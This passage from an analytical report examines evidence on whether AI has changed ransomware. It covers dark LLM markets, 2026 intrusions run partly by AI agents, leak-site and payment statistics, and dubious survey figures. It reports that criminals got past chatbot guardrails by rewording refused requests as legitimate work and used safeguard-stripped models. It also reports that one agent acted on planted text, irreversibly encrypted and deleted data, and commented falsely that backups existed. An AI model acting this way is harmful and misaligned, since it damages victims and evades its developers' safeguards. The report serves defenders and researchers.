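Halcyon could answer some of these questions from records it presumably still has. It could search only the channels and forums that were active throughout the period, use the same published list of terms for all of them, and give a figure for every month. The total number of advertisements would also help. A researcher interviewed by Help Net Security suggested tracking the share of criminal products that sellers describe as AI-powered, which would show the direction of the market, though he warned that "advertising does not mean adoption".

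The next step would be to count distinct sellers by grouping advertisements that share the same text, contact details or payment address, even if the usernames differ. If 30 sellers used bots to publish the 1,486 posts, the surge Kaiser described would be mostly a change in marketing, but 600 sellers would be strong evidence of a new trade.

Completed sales are harder to observe, but criminals leave some records of them. Some forums hold a buyer's payment until the goods arrive, cryptocurrency payments are often traceable, and police sometimes seize a seller's server. The leaked WormGPT customer database could be useful if someone confirmed that it was genuine. Renewals would be especially informative, because a customer who pays for another month has probably found a use for the tool.

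Testing the products would require comparisons that none of the examinations made. Researchers could give the same tasks to several dark LLMs, a mainstream chatbot and an ordinary open-weight model, and have experts grade the results without knowing which system produced them. Some of the users should be beginners, since Kaiser's argument centres on them. For identity fraud, testers would need permission from several KYC services, volunteers willing to have their faces and voices copied, and a rule that only the first attempt counts. Buying access would give criminals money, so the police or a research body with legal approval might have to do it.

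## Whether ransomware crews use AI in real attacks

Some ransomware crews use AI in real attacks. In the second half of 2026, four security companies described intrusions in which AI agents appeared to do much of the work inside a victim's network. Two of the companies could tell what kind of model was involved, and in both cases the attackers had used mostly mainstream commercial models, not dark LLMs. The other two could not identify the model.

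This kind of evidence is better than advertisements or forum posts because it comes from what attackers did, but its quality varies a lot. Some investigators could read the criminals' conversations with their AI agents. Others had only the commands that reached the victim's computers, and had to work out from the timing whether a person or a program had sent them.

### Two cases from 2025

In August 2025 Anthropic described a seller of AI-built ransomware in a threat intelligence report. The seller, apparently based in Britain, had used Claude to write several versions and offered them on crime forums for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic thought this person could not have written the encryption or the features for avoiding detection without Claude's help, and it closed the account.

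This seller resembles the inexperienced newcomer Kaiser worries about, but did not need a dark LLM. The product was ordinary ransomware, so a count of posts about AI tools could easily miss it. Buyers gained little, since they could already get ransomware at similar prices.

The same report described a more active criminal, who used Anthropic's coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organisations and then threatened to publish it. The criminal did not lock any files, but the attack was ransomware in the wider sense.

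In the same month, the Slovak security company ESET announced PromptLock as the first known AI-powered ransomware. The program sent instructions to an open-weight model from OpenAI, which wrote new scripts on the spot for searching, copying and locking files. ESET had found it on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for scanning, and had not seen it in an attack. Researchers at New York University then explained that they had built it as a prototype and uploaded it during testing.

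ESET correctly described how the program worked, but many readers took the announcement as news of a criminal threat, although no one had found more than a file. In the 2026 cases, by contrast, investigators saw attackers at work.

### The agent that lost the key

On 1 July 2026 the cloud security company Sysdig announced what it considered the first documented ransomware operation run from start to finish by a language model. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) gives the operator that name and describes a two-stage attack. The agent first used a known flaw to enter a server running Langflow, a program for building AI applications. There it gathered passwords and keys for cloud and AI services and looked for other machines it could reach.

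The real target was a separate server on the internet, which held a company's database and the settings its other programs relied on. The agent took over the settings service through weaknesses that had been public for years. It then encrypted 1,342 settings, deleted the originals, left a ransom note and went on to delete whole databases. According to a comment in its code, the data was already backed up elsewhere, but Sysdig found no evidence of a copy.

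The agent generated a random encryption key, displayed it once, and neither saved it nor sent it to anyone, so the victim could not have recovered the settings by paying.

Sysdig captured more than 600 pieces of code from the operation. Many contained comments explaining why the agent had chosen a target or a step, which people seldom write in commands they will use once. When a new administrator account didn't work, the agent found the likely cause and issued a 15-line correction 31 seconds later. Here and elsewhere, the corrections fitted the particular error, which is much harder to script in advance than an equally fast retry.

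The agent also acted on ordinary written text that someone had planted for it to find, which a conventional scanning program would not have done. Together, these details are strong evidence that a language model was choosing the commands. The planted text also suggests that the Langflow server was a decoy run by Sysdig, which would explain how the company captured so much.

It is weaker evidence that no person was involved. Constantin (2026) wrote in *AI agent ran a full ransomware attack solo, Sysdig says*, on the technology site The Next Web, that there had been "no human at the keyboard". But according to IT Pro's *'It’s a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading'*, Clark clarified that a person had set up the infrastructure, found the first credentials and chosen the victim. The agent then ran the intrusion. "End to end" is therefore accurate only for the part of the crime that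 took place on the victims' computers.

In *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (Scholes, 2026), Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, complained that second-hand reports had applied the name JADEPUFFER to the agent and overlooked the operator. He thought the operator looked like an amateur who had let the model lock a system without making sure anyone could unlock it.

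Walton also said the operator had not supplied a Bitcoin address, but that is less certain. The address in the note is a standard example from Bitcoin's technical documentation, so the model may have reproduced it from its training data. But it is also a working wallet that has received about 46 bitcoin over the years. Clark could not tell whether the model had made a mistake or the operator controlled the wallet.

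With or without the wallet, the attack closely resembles what Kaiser expected from a "wannabe". Her one earlier example was Sicarii. JADEPUFFER is a second, with much better evidence that AI was involved.

The operator soon became more competent. *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026) reports that later in July someone using the same contact address returned to the same Langflow server with a purpose-built ransomware program. The program could lock about 180 types of file, including the files that store trained AI models, and it protected the key in a way that should let the operator unlock them. When the agent could not download the program to the machine, it found another way to run it in less than six minutes. Sysdig reported no stolen data, and if the server was a decoy, nobody lost anything important. But if this operator could correct the worst of the earlier mistakes within weeks, other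 beginners may also correct theirs quickly.

Clark concluded from the first attack that "the skill floor for running ransomware" had fallen to the cost of running an agent. One case is too little evidence for that conclusion. The agent already had the database's administrator password when it reached the target, and Sysdig could not identify where the password came from. The victim had also left the database open to the internet. The attack shows that destroying a neglected system takes little skill, but making money from extortion also requires a working key and a victim who believes it works.

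### Affiliates who approved each step

SOCRadar's *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware* (2026), published on 20 October, attributed an AI-driven intrusion operation to affiliates of those two ransomware groups. The affiliates had left seven servers exposed. *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware Affiliates Expose 8,257 AI Messages* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the servers held AI chats, stolen credentials and 46 builds of file-locking software.

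The messages, from 133 sessions, record what the operators asked for, so they are much more direct evidence than comments in code. The operators called their system Phantom and described it as autonomous, but SOCRadar described it as "AI-executed, human-approved". A person wrote instructions for each victim and reviewed every step, while the agent carried out the intrusion, according to The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026).

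The operators used OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, with commercial models accessed through OpenRouter, a service that gives one account access to many companies' models. They also had AI keep records of victims, stolen passwords and each campaign's progress. Someone attacking dozens of organisations at once needs such records, and the Cambridge researchers had found forum members using agents for similar administrative work.

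The attacks followed a familiar course. The operators got in through flaws in remote-access and web-hosting software, including three they were actively exploiting. They then tried to take over the whole network and looked for files from executives and the finance, personnel and legal departments. Victims' reuse of passwords helped them most. In one network, a single password gave access to the remote-access system, the servers, the backups and the security management software. The operators had mixed results against the better security products, according to their own logs.

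SOCRadar's evidence fits Richard Horne's view that AI mostly helps attackers exploit old weaknesses. A human intruder with that one password could also have taken over the network, though perhaps not while attacking as many other networks at the same time.

The harm is harder to judge than the method. The Hacker News gave an estimate of 62 targeted organisations. The operators copied files out of some networks, but the number of organisations that lost data or received a ransom demand could be far below 62.

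The case also shows that a ransomware group's name is a poor guide to who uses AI. SOCRadar thought the Russian-speaking operator carried out extortion and supplied infrastructure to partners across the ransomware business. Such a supplier could bring the same AI system to several groups, much as ransomware-as-a-service spread file-locking software. Other affiliates of INC or The Gentlemen may not use AI at all.

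The Gentlemen have come up in three other investigations. KELA found in the group's leaked internal chats that members used AI selectively. Besides the control panel that one member had vibe-coded, KELA described the use of "abliterated" models, which are open-weight models altered so that they no longer refuse requests. According to a summary by SOC Prime, which sells attack-detection tools, the security company Gambit studied an affiliate who worked with Claude Code. The summary also warned that AI can accidentally cause network outages when it changes a system's configuration. An attacker's agent could therefore do expensive damage that the attacker didn't intend.

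The DFIR Report, which publishes detailed accounts of intrusions, described an April 2026 attack in which the intruder stole data and deployed The Gentlemen's ransomware. The intruder used a malware framework called TukTuk, which another analyst had judged to be AI-generated. The harm is well established, but AI's role is much less certain, and even if AI wrote TukTuk, that doesn't mean it ran the attack.

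### What Aur0ra's operators left to their agents

Aur0ra, a ransomware group active since about April 2026, gives the clearest picture of which jobs criminals hand over to AI. In late August, Sophos recovered files that the group's operators had left in Cursor, a coding assistant, along with some of their instructions in Russian. *Ransomware gang talked AI agents into doing much of its dirty work* (Markovic, 2026) summarises the findings.

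People broke into the networks and gave the agents stolen logins, a target and an objective. The agents then mapped the networks, searched shared folders, documents and backups for passwords, and moved from machine to machine with little further help. The operators stepped in to correct the agents' approach, for example by telling one to stop guessing administrators' passwords and try something quieter. The operators also decided when to run the ransomware.

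In some networks, the agents gained administrative access to the entire domain, the system that controls a company's accounts and computers. Aur0ra later named three of those victims on its leak site. This case links the agents' work to named victims more directly than any of the others.

Many affiliates most need help with the work inside a victim's network. The Cambridge researchers had found almost no evidence about whether AI could do that work, but Aur0ra's agents did it in at least some real networks. How often the agents failed is unknown.

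The operators were not beginners, however. Sophos had high confidence that they used AI to test whether their tools could get past security software, then gave similar technology to associates for Aur0ra attacks. In an earlier investigation, Sophos described an attacker who used Cursor and Claude Opus agents to build and test a hacking framework, and linked that work to known ransomware attacks and data theft. This may have been the same group at an earlier stage. Sophos said AI can reduce the technical ability an attack requires. That is plausible, but these cases don't show how much a novice would gain, because they involve people who build their own testing systems.

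Aur0ra's leak site lists only some of its victims. Public trackers list 33 claimed victims since April, according to the security company Vali Cyber. One exposed affiliate had compromised more than 20 organisations in nine countries, but only four of them appeared on the site. Some of the others may have paid, and some attacks may have stopped before anyone demanded money. UltraViolet Cyber (2026) linked one ransom payment to a laundering network that was moving money from several victims, so the group was earning some money. None of these figures separates attacks in which AI agents were important from those in which people did most of the work.

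### Reading AI from the timing of commands

Bitdefender, a Romanian security company, investigated an affiliate of the ransomware group 3AM who broke into a group of schools in Britain in September 2026, but it had no chats to read. In *3AM Hits European Schools*, Baciu reported that the attacker then linked the schools' separate computer domains so that accounts from one school would work at another. Apart from the program that locks files, the attacker relied on ordinary Windows tools and a few publicly available ones.

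Some of the commands looked as if an AI model had written them. One contacted the schools' backup software in a way that did not match the manufacturer's manual, a typical mistake for a model writing from memory. The attacker's scripts also came in numbered revisions and labelled their own output.

The timing was more unusual. After a command failed, the next attempt came 40 to 101 seconds later, whether the attacker had changed one detail or rewritten the whole command. A person would normally need longer for a rewrite. Moving on to a new task took minutes, about as long as someone might need to read the results and decide what to do. Baciu concluded that a person was probably choosing the tasks while a model handled the retries.

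The pattern is suggestive, but it comes from nine retries in one intrusion. Bitdefender could not examine the attacker's own computer, so it could not identify the model, tell whether it ran locally, or rule out that a person was copying commands and results to and from a chatbot by hand. That person would be using AI for advice, whereas an agent could keep working without them.

Baciu acknowledged these limits and called the case a hybrid. Woollacott (2026), in *Cyber researchers issue warning over 'hybrid AI' ransomware capabilities*, reported the division of labour accurately, but the line under her headline was less careful and described "AI-automated attacks". The attack on the schools was real, but it is uncertain how much of it AI carried out.

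### Whose models they were

The table sets the four cases of 2026 beside the two from 2025.

| Case | Investigator | Evidence of AI | What AI did | What people did | Harm | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware seller, 2025 | Anthropic | The seller's use of Claude | Wrote the ransomware | Directed the work and sold the product | Unknown | Mainstream |
| PromptLock, 2025 | ESET, then New York University | The program's own code | Wrote scripts to search, copy and lock files | Built it as a research prototype | None | Open-weight |
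| JADEPUFFER, 2026 | Sysdig (Clark) | Comments in the code; fast, specific corrections | Ran the intrusion, locked and deleted data, left the note | Prepared servers, found credentials, chose the victim | A company's settings and databases destroyed | Unknown |
| INC and The Gentlemen affiliates, 2026 | SOCRadar | 8,257 messages on an exposed server | Carried out intrusions and kept records | Wrote instructions and approved each step | About 62 targets; data stolen from some | Mainstream, through OpenRouter |
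| Aur0ra, 2026 | Sophos (Markovic) | Cursor files and operators' instructions | Searched networks, found passwords, gained control | Broke in, set objectives, ran the ransomware | Three of the agents' victims on the leak site | Mainstream, from several developers |
| 3AM, 2026 | Bitdefender (Baciu) | Timing of retries; typical mistakes | Probably retried and corrected commands | Probably chose the tasks | Linked schools in Britain breached | Unknown |

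None of the investigators found a dark LLM, which is the best evidence so far that mainstream models matter more to ransomware than the products sold underground. Aur0ra's operators at first used Anthropic's models almost exclusively, then added models from xAI and Moonshot and Cursor's own model, Composer. Moonshot is a Chinese company known for open-weight models, but the operators used its model through Cursor and did not need to run it themselves. Sophos thought the added models might reflect a move from building tools to attacking networks.

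The two cases with an unknown model could still change this conclusion. Sysdig couldn't see how JADEPUFFER's operator had set up the agent, so it could have used a dark LLM. Even then, the dark LLM might be a wrapper around a commercial model.

The evidence also counts against only part of Kaiser's case. The market she described includes stolen accounts for mainstream models, and logs that identify the model don't usually show whose account was used. Aur0ra's operators may have paid for Cursor or bought stolen logins on Telegram. JADEPUFFER's agent searched its first server for keys to OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Gemini, which suggests that access to mainstream models is now worth stealing during an attack. Outside investigators usually can't tell a stolen account from a paid one, though the companies that run the models often could.

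The guardrails on these models did not stop the intrusions. Both Aur0ra's operators and the affiliates whom SOCRadar studied got help by presenting the attacks as legitimate work. When a model refused a request, the affiliates often reworded it even though they could have switched models, which suggests that refusals hardly slowed them. This weakens the Cambridge researchers' argument that guardrails hold back misuse on a large scale. Forum members who complained about refusals may have been less persistent, or less skilled at presenting a crime as legitimate work.

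Kaiser expected novices to gain far more from AI than professionals. Among these cases, only JADEPUFFER's operator looks like a novice. The people behind Aur0ra and the exposed servers already knew how to break in, and they used agents to get more done. In that respect they resemble VoidLink's developer. But novices who fail are easy to miss, because an attack that is blocked early gives nobody a reason to investigate.

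### How common these attacks are

A few confirmed cases are enough to show that some ransomware crews use AI agents, but too few to estimate how many crews do or what share of attacks involve AI.

The main difficulty is that much of the evidence comes from careless operators. SOCRadar found its servers because the operators had left them exposed, and the attackers Gambit studied had made similar mistakes. Much of the public evidence about Aur0ra came from an open online directory. Operators who secure their servers are missing from this evidence, and they may use AI more or less than careless ones.

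Companies also choose which cases to publish. All four investigators sell protection against attacks, and an intrusion with an AI agent makes a good story, especially if the company can call it the first. A company has little reason to publish a ransomware case in which it found no sign of AI. Without a count of those cases, readers can't tell whether the published ones are common or rare.

Several reports may describe the same evidence. Gambit and another security company, CloudSEK, both published analyses of Aur0ra, apparently based on the same exposed directory. Counting each article as a separate case would overstate the number of AI attacks. The investigations involving The Gentlemen could also overlap, since nobody has established whether the affiliate in Gambit's report was one of the people in SOCRadar's.

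Other errors make the count too low. Bitdefender noticed the AI in the attack on the schools partly because the attacker had to retry so many commands, and there would have been much less to notice if they had worked the first time. A person who asks a chatbot for one script and pastes it into a victim's network may leave no sign of AI at all. VoidLink's finished code hadn't revealed its developer's use of AI either. The known cases are therefore a minimum, and the true number could be slightly or much higher.

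Even a complete count would not show how many of the attacks depended on AI. Sophos' chief technology officer, John Peterson, said in July that attackers still had to get in, move through the network and take data out in ways that defenders can observe. "What has changed is the clock," he said (Sophos, 2026). The cases published since then mostly fit his account. The intruders relied on reused passwords, known flaws and ordinary Windows tools, all of which worked before AI agents existed. Aur0ra's exposed affiliate got into more than 20 organisations and would probably have got into some of them with the same stolen logins and no agents, but there is no way to tell how many.

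## Whether AI has made ransomware more frequent or more costly

Ransomware gangs named about 30% more victims in 2025 than in 2024, but total payments barely changed, and nobody has shown that AI caused the rise. The investigated attacks aren't enough to show whether AI has made ransomware more frequent or more costly overall, because a few crews could use AI agents without affecting the totals. A large effect should eventually appear in the numbers of victims, gangs and payments.

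### More victims, but not mainly from new gangs

Searchlight Cyber's *Ransomware’s Record Year* counted 7,458 victims on leak sites in 2025, up about 30% from 5,728 in 2024. The number had grown about 13% from 2023 to 2024. The company, which monitors the dark web for its customers, also found 124 active groups in 2025. Of these, 73 were new, compared with 50 in 2024 and 22 in 2023. Infosecurity Magazine's *Record Number of Ransomware Victims and Groups in 2025* pointed out that these are records only since 2023, when Searchlight began tracking.

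Searchlight wrote that AI "has lowered the barrier to entry" and let new groups expand almost overnight. Its own numbers offer little support for that explanation. The table shows the five gangs with the most victims in 2025 and a remainder calculated from Searchlight's totals.

| Group | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qilin | 45 | 186 | 968 |
| Akira | 163 | 315 | 729 |
| Cl0p | 389 | 93 | 518 |
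| Play | 318 | 366 | 362 |
| INC | 46 | 165 | 338 |
| All other groups | 4,120 | 4,603 | 4,543 |
| Total | 5,081 | 5,728 | 7,458 |

The five largest gangs of 2025 account for the whole net increase in named victims in 2025, and all five were already active in 2023. The other groups' combined total fell slightly. Choosing the largest gangs of 2025 favours those that had a good year, and the total for the other groups combines newcomers' gains with the losses of gangs that shrank or closed. Some of Qilin's affiliates may also have been beginners, since leak sites list victims by gang and don't identify who broke in. But if newcomers with AI tools had caused most of the rise, it would probably have been spread across more gangs.

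Searchlight also wrote that the number of victims was growing "faster than ever". Much of the apparent acceleration comes from Cl0p, whose count fell from 389 to 93 and then rose to 518. Without Cl0p, the number of victims grew by 20% in 2024 and 23% in 2025.

A new group may be made up of existing criminals. Sinobi first appeared in July 2025 and named 180 victims by the end of the year, but Searchlight thought it was probably a rebrand or successor of two older gangs. The company gave six reasons for the appearance of new groups, and AI is part of only one, along with experience and the reuse of existing ransomware. Another reason is better tracking, which would raise the number of known groups even if no more were forming.

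Case files from the incident-response firm S-RM, which don't rely on leak sites, also suggest that the ransomware market is splitting into more groups. S-RM handled more than 800 incidents in 2025 and dealt with 67 ransomware groups, up from 58 in 2024, according to DLA Piper's *Key takeaways from the S-RM Cyber Incident Insights Report 2026* (2026).

Growth seems to have slowed in 2026. *Ransomware attacks speed up as hackers use AI tools* (Lagonsin, 2026) reported that Halcyon counted 1,988 publicly claimed attacks by 89 groups between April and June. That was 5.7% fewer than in the first quarter, which implies about 4,100 claims for the half-year. Searchlight counted 3,733 victims in the first half of 2025, so the yearly increase was roughly 10% if the two companies count in similar ways.

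The second-quarter fall came soon after the February surge in posts about AI tools, when Kaiser was expecting attacks to increase. It is weak evidence against her forecast, because one quarter is a short time and beginners who fail to break in have no victims to name. The fall may not have lasted. Campus Technology's *AI Ransomware Can Now Run Much of an Attack Without Human Help* (2026) reported in August that activity was rising, drawing on a July threat report from the security company NCC Group.

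### Why a leak site can fill up without more attacks

Leak sites are a poor record of who was attacked. They omit victims who pay quickly, and gangs can invent a victim, exaggerate a minor theft or republish data that someone else stole. Searchlight advised readers always to use its dark web data alongside other information.

These errors matter more because they change from year to year, as the share of victims who pay has been falling. In a hypothetical example, gangs attack 10,000 companies every year and name each one that refuses to pay on their leak sites. If 64% pay in the first year, 3,600 companies are listed. If 29% pay in the second, 7,100 are listed, almost twice as many, although the number of attacks is the same.

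The percentages in the example are close to estimates for 2024 and 2025 from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments. The real effect is probably smaller than in the example, because gangs often list a victim during negotiations and don't list everyone who refuses. Still, some of the 2025 rise in named victims may come from more companies refusing to pay rather than from more break-ins.

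### Payments have stayed level while recovery costs have risen

Chainalysis traced about $820 million in ransomware payments in 2025, 8% less than the $892 million now known for 2024, according to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*. But the first estimate for 2024 was $813 million, and it grew as Chainalysis identified more payments. The first estimate for 2025 is just under 1% higher than that, and Chainalysis expects it to grow to about $900 million. Payments were therefore roughly level in a year when claimed attacks rose by 50% on the count Chainalysis used. Payments were also somewhat lower than in 2020 and 2021, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%*, and ChatGPT did not exist in either of those years.

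The share of victims who paid fell from 78.9% in 2022 to 72.2% in 2023, 63.8% in 2024 and 28.8% in 2025, according to Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*. If these figures are accurate and attacks rose 50%, victims made about a third fewer payments in 2025 than in 2024. The median payment, however, rose 368% to nearly $60,000. The 2025 drop in the paying share is suspiciously steep. If Chainalysis divides the payments it has found by the number of victims that gangs claim, false claims would lower the rate, and payments it identifies later would raise it.

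Coveware, which helps companies respond to extortion, sees a different set of victims but also found fewer of them paying. The share that paid fell to a record low of 23% in the third quarter of 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *Ransomware Payments Dropped in Q3 2025*.

In the second quarter of 2026, the average ransom payment among Coveware's cases rose by 176% to $1,880,612, while the median, which better reflects what a typical victim paid, fell by half to $150,000. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) attributes the gap to a handful of very large payments, especially from law firms whose confidential records a gang called Silent Ransom had stolen. The gang got in by deceiving people rather than through automated technical attacks.

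This makes one widely reported estimate doubtful. Rapid7 calculated that ransomware became 39% more profitable between the first quarters of 2025 and 2026, and that Qilin made $193 million in the nine months to March 2026, according to CSO Online. Rapid7 worked from Coveware's average payments and payment rates instead of tracing the money, and a few huge payments can inflate an average. Qilin's estimated income is also nearly a quarter of what Chainalysis traced to all gangs in 2025, although Qilin had only 13% of the victims on Searchlight's list. Qilin may have chosen richer victims, but the estimate is too uncertain to show that ransomware gangs as a whole are earning more.

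The average cost of recovering from a ransomware attack, excluding any ransom, rose by 11% to $1.7 million, according to SecureWorld's *The Evolution of Ransomware in 2026* (2026). The figure comes from a survey of 2,158 IT and security leaders whose organisations had been victims. They answered between January and March 2026 about the previous 12 months, according to Sophos' *State of Ransomware Report 2026* (2026), so the survey mostly covers the period before the cases in which investigators observed AI agents at work.

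Half of the attacks in the same survey began with malicious email or phishing, while the share that began with a software flaw fell by 14 percentage points to 18%. This is consistent with AI helping criminals write more convincing messages, but not with automated exploitation of flaws already driving ransomware in 2025. However, the survey did not cover how criminals wrote their emails, and phishing could have grown for other reasons.

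### What "linked to AI" meant in the 84% claim

On 14 October 2026, CBS News published a much more alarming figure in *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds*. The report came from Semperis, which protects identity systems, the software that controls who can log in to what. Semperis polled 1,200 IT and security professionals in nine countries.

Semperis' *Ransomware Risk Report* uses a broad definition when it says that 84% of attacks "weaponized AI in some way". It also reports that 40% of respondents had been victims of an AI-based attack and that 44% said attackers had exploited the respondents' own AI agents or systems. These two narrower figures add up to 84%, so Semperis may have added them together, which would be correct only if no respondent reported both.

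If so, the AI belonged to the victim in more than half of the "linked" attacks. An intruder might log in with a stolen password and then use the company's own chatbot to search its files. That is a security problem, but it doesn't mean criminals have better tools or that AI helped them get in.

*Ransomware pressure now reaches employees' homes and families* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that everyone surveyed worked for an organisation that had suffered at least one successful ransomware attack. Because the sample excludes organisations that were never attacked or stopped every attack, the survey can't show whether AI makes attacks more common or more likely to succeed.

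The headline also misreported a share of victims as a share of attacks. CBS News reports in its opening sentence that 84% of surveyed victims had experienced attacks involving AI, and 69% of the organisations had suffered several successful attacks within a year. For example, if 100 victims suffered three attacks each and 84 of them reported AI in one of the three, the share of victims would be 84%, but the share of attacks would be 84 out of 300, or 28%.

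Victims can seldom tell whether attackers used AI, since even the specialists who investigated the intrusions of 2026 were sometimes unsure. Other answers in the Semperis survey suggest that respondents understood the questions loosely or were an unusual group. Some 19% reported that attackers had physically intruded, and 23% reported false emergency calls that sent police to an employee's or relative's location. If those rates applied to ransomware in general, physical intrusions would be a routine part of attacks. The survey also found that 59% said their organisation had paid a ransom, about twice the rate that Chainalysis estimated for 2025.

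In another survey with a similar question, Proofpoint's *2026 AI-Era Ransomware Report* (2026), 65% of victims "confirmed" that AI had made the attack more effective. *Two-Thirds of Ransomware Victims Say AI Boosted Attack Effectiveness* (Palmer, 2026) probably describes the same result, but more carefully presents it as something victims say. Victims can confirm that an email looked convincing, but they usually can't tell whether AI wrote it. Proofpoint sells email security, and its report emphasises that attackers get in through people.

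### The 80% paper

An earlier figure seems consistent with Semperis's. In *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven* (2025), Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues attributed 2,272 of 2,811 ransomware incidents (80.83%) to criminals who used AI. Two of the four authors were affiliated with the business school of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and two worked for the company Safe Security.

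The paper lists eight "AI-enabled" gangs and the number of attacks by each, from 815 for LockBit to 74 for Funksec. The numbers add up to exactly 2,272. Siegel and colleagues apparently decided which gangs used AI and then counted every attack by those gangs. If one LockBit affiliate had used a chatbot to write one phishing email, all 815 LockBit attacks would have counted as AI-enabled.

The evidence about the gangs was also thin. For Akira, the paper cites a web page with the phrase "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025" in its title. That prediction is not evidence of how Akira carried out its 314 attacks, nearly all of which the paper dates to 2023 and 2024. The paper also gives the 2017 WannaCry and NotPetya outbreaks as examples of AI-powered attacks. Its sample was small, at about a quarter of the number of victims that Searchlight found on leak sites in 2023 and 2024.

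The security researcher Kevin Beaumont called the paper "absolutely ridiculous" and said it gave no evidence for describing almost every major gang as using AI, according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*. MIT's business school took the paper down and said it was being updated. Siegel replied that its main points were that criminals were using AI more, that someone should find a way to measure this, and that companies could prepare. Those points are reasonable but don't support the number in the paper's title.

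The 80% figure depends on the reputation of gangs and the 84% figure on the impressions of victims, so they do not confirm each other. Neither comes from examining a representative sample of attacks for signs of AI.

### Halcyon's attack figures and its survey

In her talk, Kaiser said that attacks had risen 20% since 2023 and that 80% of attacks hit smaller firms. Reports disagree about which attacks the 20% rise covers. Computer Weekly applied it to attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, while CSO Online applied it to ransomware as a whole.

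Halcyon's estimate is modest if CSO Online is right, since the number of victims on Searchlight's list rose by 47% between 2023 and 2025. If Computer Weekly is right, the total could have risen, stayed level or fallen, depending on what happened to larger firms. In either case, most of the period came before the surge in AI posts that Kaiser described, so that surge can't explain the 20%.

The second figure doesn't measure the risk to each firm. If smaller firms account for 80% of attacks, they suffer four times as many as larger firms in total, but each small firm can still be less likely to be hit because there are many more small firms. In an invented example, a country has 99,000 small firms and 1,000 large ones, and 1,000 of these firms are each hit by one ransomware attack in a year. With the same 80% share, 800 of the 99,000 small firms are hit, or about 0.8%, compared with 200 of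 the 1,000 large firms, or 20%. A large firm is therefore about 25 times as likely to be hit.

Small firms may still suffer more when attacked. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) found that organisations with 100 to 250 employees were falling further behind larger ones at stopping attackers before they encrypted data.

Halcyon also commissioned a survey of 100 American security chiefs and other senior executives, which ended in mid-February 2026. In Halcyon's *The Ransomware Gap in the AI Era* (2026), 78% said AI had made ransomware attacks more effective, and only 6% thought it had improved their own defences. These opinions may be well informed, because most respondents had led security teams for at least six years, but they were not asked to identify AI in particular attacks.

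In the same survey, 99% of the executives were confident that they could detect an attack, yet 49% of those whose organisations had been victims admitted that they had noticed the last one too late to prevent significant damage. This is a reason for caution, because people who misjudge their own defences may also misjudge their attackers' tools. Every respondent worked for a company with at least 500 employees, so the survey did not cover the small firms that worry Kaiser most. Halcyon, which sells specialised ransomware protection, concluded from the survey that companies needed it.

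### Other reasons for the growth

The simplest rival explanation for the large number of gangs is that old ones have split. Searchlight saw big groups breaking into smaller ones after police action, and members leaving to start their own operations. This can increase the number of groups without adding any criminals. Splitting explains the growth in victims less well, since people who change gangs do not necessarily attack more often.

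Akira exploited a single software flaw to reach record attack volumes in July and August 2025, according to Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025). The gang attacked medium-sized companies in bulk and demanded relatively small ransoms, and a higher share of its victims paid than average. Akira named 414 more victims in 2025 than in 2024, almost a quarter of the net rise on Searchlight's list, though Coveware does not say how many of them were attacked through that flaw.

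Lower payment rates give every gang a reason to attack more, since a gang needs about 16 victims to get ten payments when 64% of them pay, and about 35 when 29% do. Falling payment rates could therefore increase the real number of attacks, as well as the number of companies named on leak sites for refusing to pay. Leaving aside I.T. budgets and law enforcement, this is probably the alternative to AI that explains most of the pattern in 2025, because it accounts for gangs naming many more victims while earning almost no additional income.

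It doesn't rule out AI, however. A gang needs more labour to attack twice as many victims, and AI agents could supply it. SOCRadar found the servers of some INC and The Gentlemen affiliates, who were using agents to work on dozens of organisations. INC's victim count doubled in 2025, and by June 2026 The Gentlemen had overtaken Qilin as the most active group. This suggests agents may have helped both gangs grow, but Halcyon credited The Gentlemen's rise to custom tools for disabling security products, and nobody knows how many of either gang's affiliates used agents.

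*AI Driven Ransomware Fuels Rise in New Cyberthreat Groups*, published by ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and managers, makes a stronger claim for AI. It argues that the gap between novice and advanced criminals is shrinking and that less experienced groups can now run larger campaigns. If this were already a major cause of growth, new and inexperienced groups should be taking a rising share of victims. In 2025 the largest gangs' share rose instead, although the trend may have changed since AI agents improved in 2026.

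### What would show that AI caused a rise

Researchers would need to compare criminals who use AI with similar criminals who don't. Leaked or seized records might show when each affiliate of a gang started using AI agents. Suppose affiliates who adopt agents go from an average of four victims a month each to ten, while other affiliates of the same gang go from four to six. Two of the six extra victims would reflect the general rise, and AI might account for the other four. The comparison would be convincing only if both groups' victim counts had been rising at the same pace beforehand, since the most ambitious criminals may be the first to adopt AI.

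Researchers could also test for an effect when an AI company bans a ransomware crew. If the company shared the date of the ban, they could check whether the crew's attacks fell in the following weeks while those of other crews did not. This test could miss a real effect, because a crew that switched to another model would show no drop.

Insurers' records would measure the overall risk better than leak sites. An insurer knows how many companies it covers and hears from victims whether or not they pay. If the investigators it hires checked every case for signs of AI and recorded whether they found any, the insurer could tell whether AI-assisted attacks were adding to the total or replacing attacks people used to carry out by hand.

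## Which countermeasures each view supports

Companies and governments have to choose defences before anyone knows how much AI has changed ransomware. The three views largely agree on what a company should do inside its own network, but they differ more on what police and AI companies should do because each identifies a different source of danger.

Kaiser told her London audience to prepare for many low-skill attackers as well as continued attacks from skilled groups. According to Infosecurity Magazine, she wanted companies to use AI to spot suspicious behaviour and respond automatically by isolating infected machines, disabling stolen logins and revoking tokens. Tokens keep a user logged in, so an intruder who holds one may still have access after the victim changes the password.

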